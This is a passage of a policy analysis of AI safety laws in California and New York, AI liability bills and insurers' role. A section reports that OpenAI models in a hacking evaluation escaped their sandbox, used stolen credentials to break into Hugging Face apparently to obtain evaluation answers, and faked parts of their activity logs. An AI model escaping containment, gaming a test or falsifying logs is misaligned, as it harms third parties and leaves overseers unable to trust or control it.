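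OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about it, an unusual step for a state bill, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Democrats in the state legislature were much more supportive, and the state Senate had approved an early version 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024)).

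Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out a California-only law.

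Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models was probably not his main reason for vetoing it. The law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models, and it puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue, a test SB 1047 did not have. The main difference between the two is what they require of companies.

### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that outsiders evaluate the results, an approach the group called "trust but verify". The report cited the tobacco industry, which hid its own findings that smoking causes cancer.

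Wiener's SB 53, which would protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, had already passed the Senate 37 to 0. In July 2025 he added the working group's ideas to it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the group's report may have given him the go-ahead. The group gave a cautious governor expert advice to point to, as the Law Commissions had done for British ministers. It settled less than the Law Commissions had, though, because both sides kept citing its report to support their own positions. Committee staff cited it in favor of audits, and business groups cited its warning against defining the law's reach by company size.

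### What SB 53 requires

The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the capabilities that would trigger concern, the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, protection against theft of the model, and risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

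"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

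All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get protection from retaliation. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The truck provisions pending in Congress are stricter on this point, because they measure the truck against a human driver.

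### What changed between July and September 2025

An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated July 16, 2025, describes the strongest version of the bill. The committee had just added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. By September 5, about seven weeks later, the bill no longer included the audits.

| Subject | Bill after the July hearing | Text of September 5 |
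|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Published assessments, with redactions | Confidential summaries sent to OES |
| Loss of control that counts as an incident | Any that causes death, injury or damage to property | Only if it causes death or injury |
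| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating which companies are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| City and county rules on the same risks | Not overridden | Overridden if adopted since January 1, 2025 |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The change in the last row made the bill stricter, as did two other changes in September, which added an explicit duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks and the basic report for smaller developers. The rest mostly weakened it. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behavior, and those people now have no protection under this law. The late narrowing of eligibility is Winshell's main criticism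 of the law in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

The damage to employees may be smaller. California already protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, and SB 53 made it a violation for a company to breach its own published framework. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a breach would probably have a claim under the older law.

### Who asked for the changes

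According to the committee's September analysis, the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". At a hearing on September 11, Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, said the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's office and others (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025)). Nobody said publicly who had asked for which amendment.

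In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in the safety framework, so that change is the easiest to credit to them. On most other subjects, they wanted him to take his existing changes further. They thought a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought existing whistleblower law was enough, and worried that hackers or foreign governments could steal the confidential summaries from OES.

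The higher revenue threshold does not fit this pattern, because the trade groups objected to any exemption based on size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The threshold was probably a response to the concern about startups that investors had raised against SB 1047. There is no similar evidence for why the audits were removed. The most likely explanation is the governor's office, since Wiener had lost one bill to a veto and needed Newsom's signature on this one. In July 2026, Wiener told KQED that he and the governor had worked to produce a bill "that he would sign".

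Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and noted that it already did most of what SB 53 required. It also warned that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. This fits Yandle's theory, since the law would impose costs on Anthropic's competitors that Anthropic already bore.

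OpenAI avoided taking a position on SB 53 by name. It wrote to Newsom that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with the state's, according to a news story that aggregoctt reposted as *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. The law partly allows this by letting OES accept a federal rule as a substitute if it is at least as strict. Andreessen Horowitz argued that such state AI bills risked violating the constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce. At the hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position. He replied that he couldn't speak for them, though their trade associations had already spoken.

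Registered supporters included the state labor federation, SEIU California and an ironworkers' council, along with AI safety organizations, children's advocates and privacy groups. No insurer, trial lawyers' association or disability organization appears on either side. Labor's support also seems weaker than its support for the quota laws. Unions did not sponsor the bill, and no union representative spoke at the September hearing, although the committee had called it at short notice. The law does give labor three of the fourteen seats on the panel planning CalCompute.

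The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and it then passed the Assembly 45 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8 (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). In the 80-member Assembly, 45 votes was only four more than the bill needed, so the concessions may have mattered there too. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

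### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member. In September San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's legislators had largely kept their stiff fines while California's had weakened key provisions.

The difference did not last. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators then bargained to restore some of their own terms (City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)). Hochul announced the agreement in December 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature amends it the following session, which lets them rewrite a bill without vetoing it.

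| | RAISE as passed | California's SB 53 | RAISE as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company covered if | It spent over $100 million on training | Its revenue exceeds $500 million (full duties) | Its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
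| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislators won an office with its own staff, which can ask questions as well as receive incident reports, and a three-day reporting deadline, much shorter than California's fifteen days. But Hochul got the two largest changes, lower penalties and the removal of the release ban. She could ask for them because California had already passed a weaker law that the industry could accept. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

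### Later state laws

Illinois has since become the third state with a law on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has considered overriding such laws, but they remain in force.

California's governor has also accepted independent audits of AI companies. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). No other state requires either. The difference from rules on catastrophic risk is probably who benefits. Parents know which children a chatbot might harm, and several have organized, which the future victims of a catastrophe cannot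 do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first serious test came that summer. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. It ran the models in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetches software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to get the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the evaluation.

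OpenAI did not have to report this to California. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of OES said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The 2025 amendments may have made the difference. Under the July text, a company would have had to report losing control of a model if that damaged property or "rights in money", and a break-in to its servers could well have met that test. The September text kept only death and bodily injury.

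A separate category of reportable incident might have applied even under the final text. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit that behavior. The research nonprofit METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception does not clearly apply. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company deciding whether to report will usually interpret such a phrase in its own favor.

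Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that the bill would have introduced mandatory audits and required companies to guard against loss of control. Both men had worked to pass the bills, and Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, so they had reasons to see the veto as a mistake. The claim about audits is well supported, since SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. Keeping the audit clause that was dropped from SB 53 would have made no difference, because it would not have taken effect until 2030. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They examined 18 days of activity and agreed not to judge how well the company had responded.

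Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack. There is little other evidence about enforcement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies' reports to OES are exempt from public records requests, and the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 1, 2027.

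KQED also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels. Some of this may have happened before SB 53 took effect, but the law would not have prevented it, since a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason. Anthropic had argued that the law would keep competition from eroding safety programs, but so far it seems only to have made the erosion easier to see.

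### A base to build on, or the strong parts given up

Supporters of the compromise say that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules and will learn from disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers, called SB 53 "a critical first step" that would still need better outside assessment and fuller incident reporting. Some of the writers have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law, including Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and is now at Anthropic, and another who is at OES. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

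Critics answer that the bills lost the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large penalties, which were the provisions that could have forced a company to do something it did not want to do. What remains is close to what the biggest developers had already promised. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company in the top tier. Critics also argue that a weak law can do harm by letting a governor say the problem is solved. When Mission Local asked about the SB 1047 veto, Newsom's spokesperson pointed to SB 53.

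The evidence so far supports the critics on what SB 53 does, and is mixed on what it will lead to. The law was supposed to produce information, but the public learned of the most important incident of its first year from the two companies involved. New York's experience weakens the idea that lawmakers can build on SB 53, because the law was used there as a reason to remove provisions. The warehouse quota laws also spread only after California had weakened its own.

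SB 53 did give California a definition of a frontier developer and an agency to receive reports, and legislators can amend it much more easily than they could pass a new law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but has called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the hack. Wiener said early in 2026 that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

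On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Attorney General Bonta is backing a bill with what its supporters call "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). The legislature has not voted on any of these proposals, and Governor Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign any that pass.

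## Trial lawyers and insurers in disputes over who pays for AI harm

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave enforcement to state officials, so people injured by AI systems must seek compensation under other laws. Trial lawyers want to make claims under those laws easier to win. Insurers will pay many of the claims unless they exclude AI harm from their policies.

### One injury, two kinds of claim

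Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant built on another company's AI model. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The assistant wrongly answers yes, and the customer suffers kidney damage that costs $400,000 in treatment and lost wages. (The case and its figures are invented.)

To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the pharmacy had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused the loss. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If checking every answer against a database of drug interactions would cost $1 million a year and prevent ten such injuries, each causing a $400,000 loss, skipping the check saved $1 million and exposed customers to $4 million of harm. A jury might put 60 percent of the blame on the pharmacy, 30 percent on the model's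 developer and 10 percent on the customer, who ignored the leaflet in the box. The pharmacy would then owe $240,000 and the developer $120,000.

The developer's share is the hardest to prove. A court can order a company to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes a little too far when it calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" where the evidence about design and training is inside a few companies. But the customer's lawyer would have to pay experts to interpret the documents, and a $400,000 claim may not cover the cost.

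A product liability claim is about the product itself. The customer could argue that a safer design was practical, or that the developer failed to warn that the model made mistakes about medicines. Under strict liability, a developer can be liable even if it was careful. But many courts judge a design by comparing costs and harms, so the database check would matter here too.

A product liability claim over an AI model requires a court to treat the model as a product, and courts have often treated software as a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim go forward against a chatbot's developer. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A model can also change after release, which makes it harder to determine which design was defective.

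A contract can change who pays after the jury has divided the blame. If the pharmacy had promised to cover the developer's legal losses, as the institute says small firms often must, it would pay all $360,000. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state bill that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The bill would also authorize joint and several liability, which would let the customer collect the whole $360,000 from either company and would matter most if the pharmacy were bankrupt.

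### What trial lawyers won in California

AB 316 of 2025, a separate bill from the 2023 truck bill with the same number, bars companies from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about fares, calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity." The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff found no defendant who had successfully used the argument AB 316 bars.

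Two children's safety groups sponsored AB 316. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents the state's trial lawyers, supported it alongside the Teamsters, nurses and the state labor federation. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet worried that judges would read it as barring any evidence about the AI. Senate amendments on September 2 clarified this point, and under the final law a defendant could still argue that the injured person's own mistake caused the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen the error (AGORA's *California AB 316*). The Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The unanimous vote suggests that the law took little away from companies, and one of its supporters told the committee that it did not make cases any easier to prove.

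SB 243, from the same year, gave injured people more legal recourse. Operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, must tell users that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The Assembly narrowed the operators' duties and removed independent audits but kept this private right of action (California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025)). The Future of Privacy Forum noted that damage claims could be large.

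Trial lawyers will benefit from the right to sue in SB 243, but the law's best-known supporters were other groups. A legislative analysis lists pediatricians and Common Sense Media, a children's media group, as backers, and an industry coalition led by TechNet as the main opponent (California Legislature). The right to sue has since made changes to the law more consequential. When legislators proposed stronger protections for minors, trade groups objected partly because of how the changes would interact with that right (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

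### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

Jerry McNerney, the senator behind the "No Robo Bosses" bills, introduced SB 813 in 2025 to have private organizations certify AI systems as safe. The attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, and certification would have been a complete defense against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the group Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

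The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified driving system but sends its self-driving cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the system's developer, and the certifier would have risked only its state designation. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

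The Consumer Attorneys proposed a different use for certification. A company could tell the jury that it had met a good standard, and the jury could decide whether that amounted to reasonable care. The final law comes very close to this. Applied to the pharmacy case, the bill's successive versions would have worked as follows:

| Version | If the model was certified or audited |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The customer loses against both companies unless the misconduct was intentional |
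| April 2025 amendments | The court presumes that the developer was careful, but the customer can introduce evidence against this; the pharmacy gets no presumption |
| January 2026 | No presumption for either company |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | The audit is evidence, but does not decide the case |

The enacted text makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). It does not require developers to get an audit. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set up a way to designate expert auditors. The Senate gave final approval by a vote of 37 to 0.

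The shield's removal is better evidence of the trial lawyers' influence than AB 316, because it matches what they asked for. But a coalition of child-safety and technology groups had also demanded it, and the committee's staff made the same case. The Chamber and TechNet opposed the 2025 bill too, even though their members would have gained immunity, because it gave industry too little say over the certifiers and left key terms undefined. By July 2026 the Consumer Attorneys were no longer listed among the opponents in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but TechNet was.

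### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025. It would settle the question left open in *Garcia* by defining AI systems as products, and it would create a federal claim for harm they cause. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue (Senate Judiciary Committee). They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous defects.

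Under the bill, a company that only uses the system, like the pharmacy, would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. It could also ask the court to dismiss the claims against it if the developer was available and able to pay (Barnes & Thornburg). So the bill would move much of the $360,000 from the pharmacy to the developer. States could keep stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Teamsters wanted the same arrangement for trucks.

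The trial lawyers' association, AAJ, endorsed Durbin and Hawley's bill to let victims sue AI companies, as did parents' groups and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53 (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). AAJ had taken the same position in a statement to an earlier Senate forum on AI, in which Domnick wrote for the association, "Without public accountability, there is no safety." Reason predicted in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific objection is that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, when companies could not have planned for its rules.

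The AI LEAD Act gained cosponsors in 2026, including Peter Welch of Vermont, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as only introduced at the end of August. It will expire when this Congress ends in January, and Durbin is retiring. Other proposals have appeared since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems:

- Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal court (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
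- Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a bill that combines strict liability and negligence claims with an override of state AI rules. She had not introduced it when Barnes & Thornburg reviewed it.

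Victims of a hack, like people hit by a driverless truck, are rarely bound by an arbitration clause. But the hacking bills have to address intent. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for people. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, but also argued that ordinary injury law could already adapt (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

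The main federal bill in the other direction is the RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its tool with a client, as long as the developer has published how the model works and its known limits. If a pharmacist had read the assistant's answer aloud to the customer, the developer might owe nothing. None of these liability bills has become law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up a conflict over who pays. The administration's support makes it harder for Republicans to dismiss lawsuits as a Democratic cause.

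### When insurers fought for air bags

Insurers have sometimes pushed for safety rules themselves. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit air bags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, reasoning that most carmakers would choose automatic belts and drivers would detach them. State Farm, the country's largest car insurer, and an insurers' trade association sued over the cancellation.

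In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring air bags alone. The Court said the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The agency's new rule in 1984, the one at issue in *Geier*, still let carmakers choose among devices. In 1991 Congress used a must-pass highway funding bill to require air bags for both front seats, in cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

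Insurers deserve clear credit for the 1983 decision, since they brought the case, but less for the 1991 law. By then Chrysler was already fitting driver's air bags as standard and advertising them, so much of the industry's resistance had gone.

Car insurers had a financial motive, since they pay for crash injuries and air bags reduce those injuries at the carmakers' expense. They could also show that air bags worked, using claims records and the crash research they fund through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

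### Excluding AI from policies

Several insurers have tried to avoid covering AI claims. In 2025 W.R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering executives and professional mistakes. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, which could include an ordinary error in a report that an employee wrote with a chatbot's help.

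Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published three exclusions for general business liability policies, available from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, systems that learn from data to produce text, images, code and similar content. The second removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work. The forms are optional, so their publication does not show how many policies include them. AIG, another large insurer, filed its own exclusion with regulators but said in November 2025 that it had no plans to use it.

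If the pharmacy's policy had the broadest exclusion, the pharmacy might have to pay its $240,000 itself. A separate policy for pharmacists' professional errors might still cover that amount, unless it had an exclusion like Berkley's. So whether the customer gets paid may depend on policy wording the customer has never seen.

Specialist insurers are selling some of the missing cover. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay when a system performs much worse than in its initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, tests AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. This testing is the closest AI equivalent to insurers' old role in car safety, but it applies only to companies that choose to buy a policy.

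### Whether insurers could push for safety standards

Insurers have so far not lobbied on the main AI liability bills for rules that would cut their losses from AI accidents. No insurer appears on either side in the committee analyses of AB 316 and SB 813, or among the AI LEAD Act's endorsers. Insurers' trade associations have been much more active on self-driving cars. The hopeful argument is that an insurer that has to pay for AI accidents will charge careless companies more, refuse to cover the worst and lobby for rules that cut its losses. Insurers have the money and legal skill to do this.

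Part of the difference is that car insurers could not easily exclude crashes, which are what people buy the policy for, while business insurers can exclude AI and keep the customer. Business insurers also lack the loss data that made air bags an easy case. To price a policy, they need to estimate how often claims will occur and how large they will be, but AI's record is short, and each new model makes part of it obsolete. Independent audits could help, but in 2025 the California Chamber and its allies described the auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". Better records would also help. At the hearing where Ohm testified, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended preserving the written reasoning of AI agents. That would give insurers something like the crash data they want from self-driving cars.

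Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million AI claim in a year. It can expect about ten claims, totaling $10 million. If the claims are independent, charging each business a little over $1,000 will usually be enough. But if all the businesses rely on the same model and one flaw causes claims at a tenth of them, the insurer owes $1 billion.

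Insurers can limit their losses from AI harm by capping total payouts, covering customers who use different models and sharing the risk with reinsurers. Governments have stepped in before to deal with the largest losses. Since 1957 a federal law has combined private insurance for nuclear plants with a limit on the industry's total liability. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer that coverage again and agreed to pay part of very large losses. The terrorism law is the closer parallel to AI because it responded to insurers' refusal to cover a risk. But a liability cap leaves some victims unpaid if losses exceed it, and a public guarantee gives developers less reason to be careful unless the government sets safety conditions in return.

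Holding developers liable without requiring them to buy insurance could make insurers more reluctant to cover AI, since it would add to the claims they fear. The largest developers might pay their own claims, which would leave insurers with little influence over the companies that build the most capable models. Compulsory insurance would keep insurers and the largest developers in the market, much as British law makes motor insurers pay first when a car is driving itself. However, American insurers might welcome one part of the AI LEAD Act, which would give an insurer that had paid the pharmacy's claim a better chance of recovering the money from the developer.

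## Which safety provisions are traded away

The California legislature kept the right to sue in its 2025 chatbot law but removed the independent audits. Almost every other measure in the eight contests also lost something. The table compares twelve of the measures, since three contests produced more than one. The strongest version of each measure is the strictest text anyone formally put before a legislature or agency, including failed amendments.

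| Measure, with its strongest version | Outcome | What it lost | Who wanted that | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic train braking, running by the end of 2015 | Enacted 2008, amended 2015 | Three to five years | Railroads, chemical producers, commuter lines | Congress and President Obama |
| Two-person train crews, with no one-person trains carrying hazardous materials | Federal rule in force | The outright ban, and prior permission for some small railroads | Probably the small railroads | The Federal Railroad Administration; unions still backed the rule |
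| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, with a "high" safety test and general access rules | Enacted 2024 | Both | The government | Labour and other peers, who let the bill pass |
| California's warehouse quota law, with a state standard on strain injuries | Enacted 2021 | The standard, and some of the courts' powers | Chamber of Commerce, moderate Democrats | Teamsters and a warehouse workers' group |
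| California's limits on automated firing, with notices about even minor software | Vetoed 2025; narrower bill enacted 2026 | The notices about minor software | Governor Newsom, business groups | Senator McNerney and the unions |
| Colorado's AI Act, with a duty of reasonable care from February 2026 | Enacted 2024, replaced 2026 | The duty, the impact assessments and eleven months | Technology companies, Governor Polis | Both chambers, almost unanimously |
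| California's driver rule for heavy trucks, with no end date | Vetoed 2023 | Its permanence, then everything | Truck developers, Newsom | The Teamsters accepted a five-year guarantee |
| D.C.'s robotaxi bill, with no service until officials approved it | Died in committee 2026 | Approval became automatic if officials ran late; a liability rule for privately owned cars | Not on record, though applicants gained | Councilmember Allen; the unions opposed the bill anyway |
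| The federal highway bill, with an operator on large automated buses | Approved by a House committee | The bus rule, and some of the liability of ride platforms | Leaders of both parties on buses, Republicans on liability | Transport unions, which praised the bill without the bus rule |
| California's AI safety law, with a ban on releasing dangerous models | Vetoed 2024; weaker law enacted 2025 | The ban, the audits and most of the penalties | Developers, investors, Newsom | Senator Wiener and AI safety groups |
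| New York's RAISE Act, with a similar ban | Enacted 2025, amended 2026 | The ban and most of the penalties | Governor Hochul, technology groups | The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes |
| California's chatbot law, with independent audits | Enacted 2025 | The audits | Probably the coalition led by TechNet | The Assembly |

The fourth column is the least certain. Legislators seldom say who asked for a cut, so "probably" marks an inference from who would gain or who had fought the bill. New York's case is one of the better documented. The American Prospect reported that Hochul's rewrite moved toward what industry groups had demanded, and that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. This suggests industry influence, but Hochul's text was nearly a copy of California's law, which a cautious governor might have chosen anyway.

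### Counting the cuts

One measure can appear in several rows of the next table. "Kept" means the provision was roughly intact in the latest text, even if the bill then failed. Local powers are those that states or cities already had. Every law has a start date, so the last row counts only the two dates that legislators postponed.

| Type of provision | Dropped | Narrowed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
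| Approval before use, or a ban on unsafe release | 2 (California and New York AI laws) | 2 (train crews, D.C.) | 1 (Britain) |
| Human operators | 0 | 3 (train crews, California trucks, highway bill) | 0 |
| Liability and access to courts | 0 | 3 (warehouses, D.C., highway bill) | 1 (chatbots) |
| Size of penalties | 0 | 2 (California and New York AI laws) | 0 |
| Independent audits | 2 (California AI law, chatbots) | 0 | 0 |
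| Breadth of coverage | 0 | 5 (warehouses, automated firing, D.C., California and New York AI laws) | 0 |
| Local powers | 1 (train crews) | 1 (California AI law) | 2 (Britain, highway bill) |
| Compliance dates | 0 | 2 (train braking, Colorado) | Not counted |

Of the 27 entries, 18 were narrowed, five were dropped and four were kept. Legislators mostly narrowed the provisions that set amounts, such as fines and revenue thresholds, because changing a figure lets both sides say they compromised.

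Four of the five dropped provisions, the two release bans and the two audit requirements, would have let someone outside a company challenge its judgment that a product was safe. The fifth is the state laws on train crews, which federal regulators expect their own rule to override. Two of the biggest losses fit none of the eight types but follow the same pattern. One would have let California's workplace safety agency decide what pace of warehouse work was too fast, and the other would have let Colorado's attorney general challenge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

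The most common concession was narrower coverage, which can matter more than it seems to. In New York, the 2026 amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. City & State New York pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. A company could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and escape the main duties while its revenue stayed below the threshold. New York also stopped requiring developers to publish their safety plans before they release a model (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

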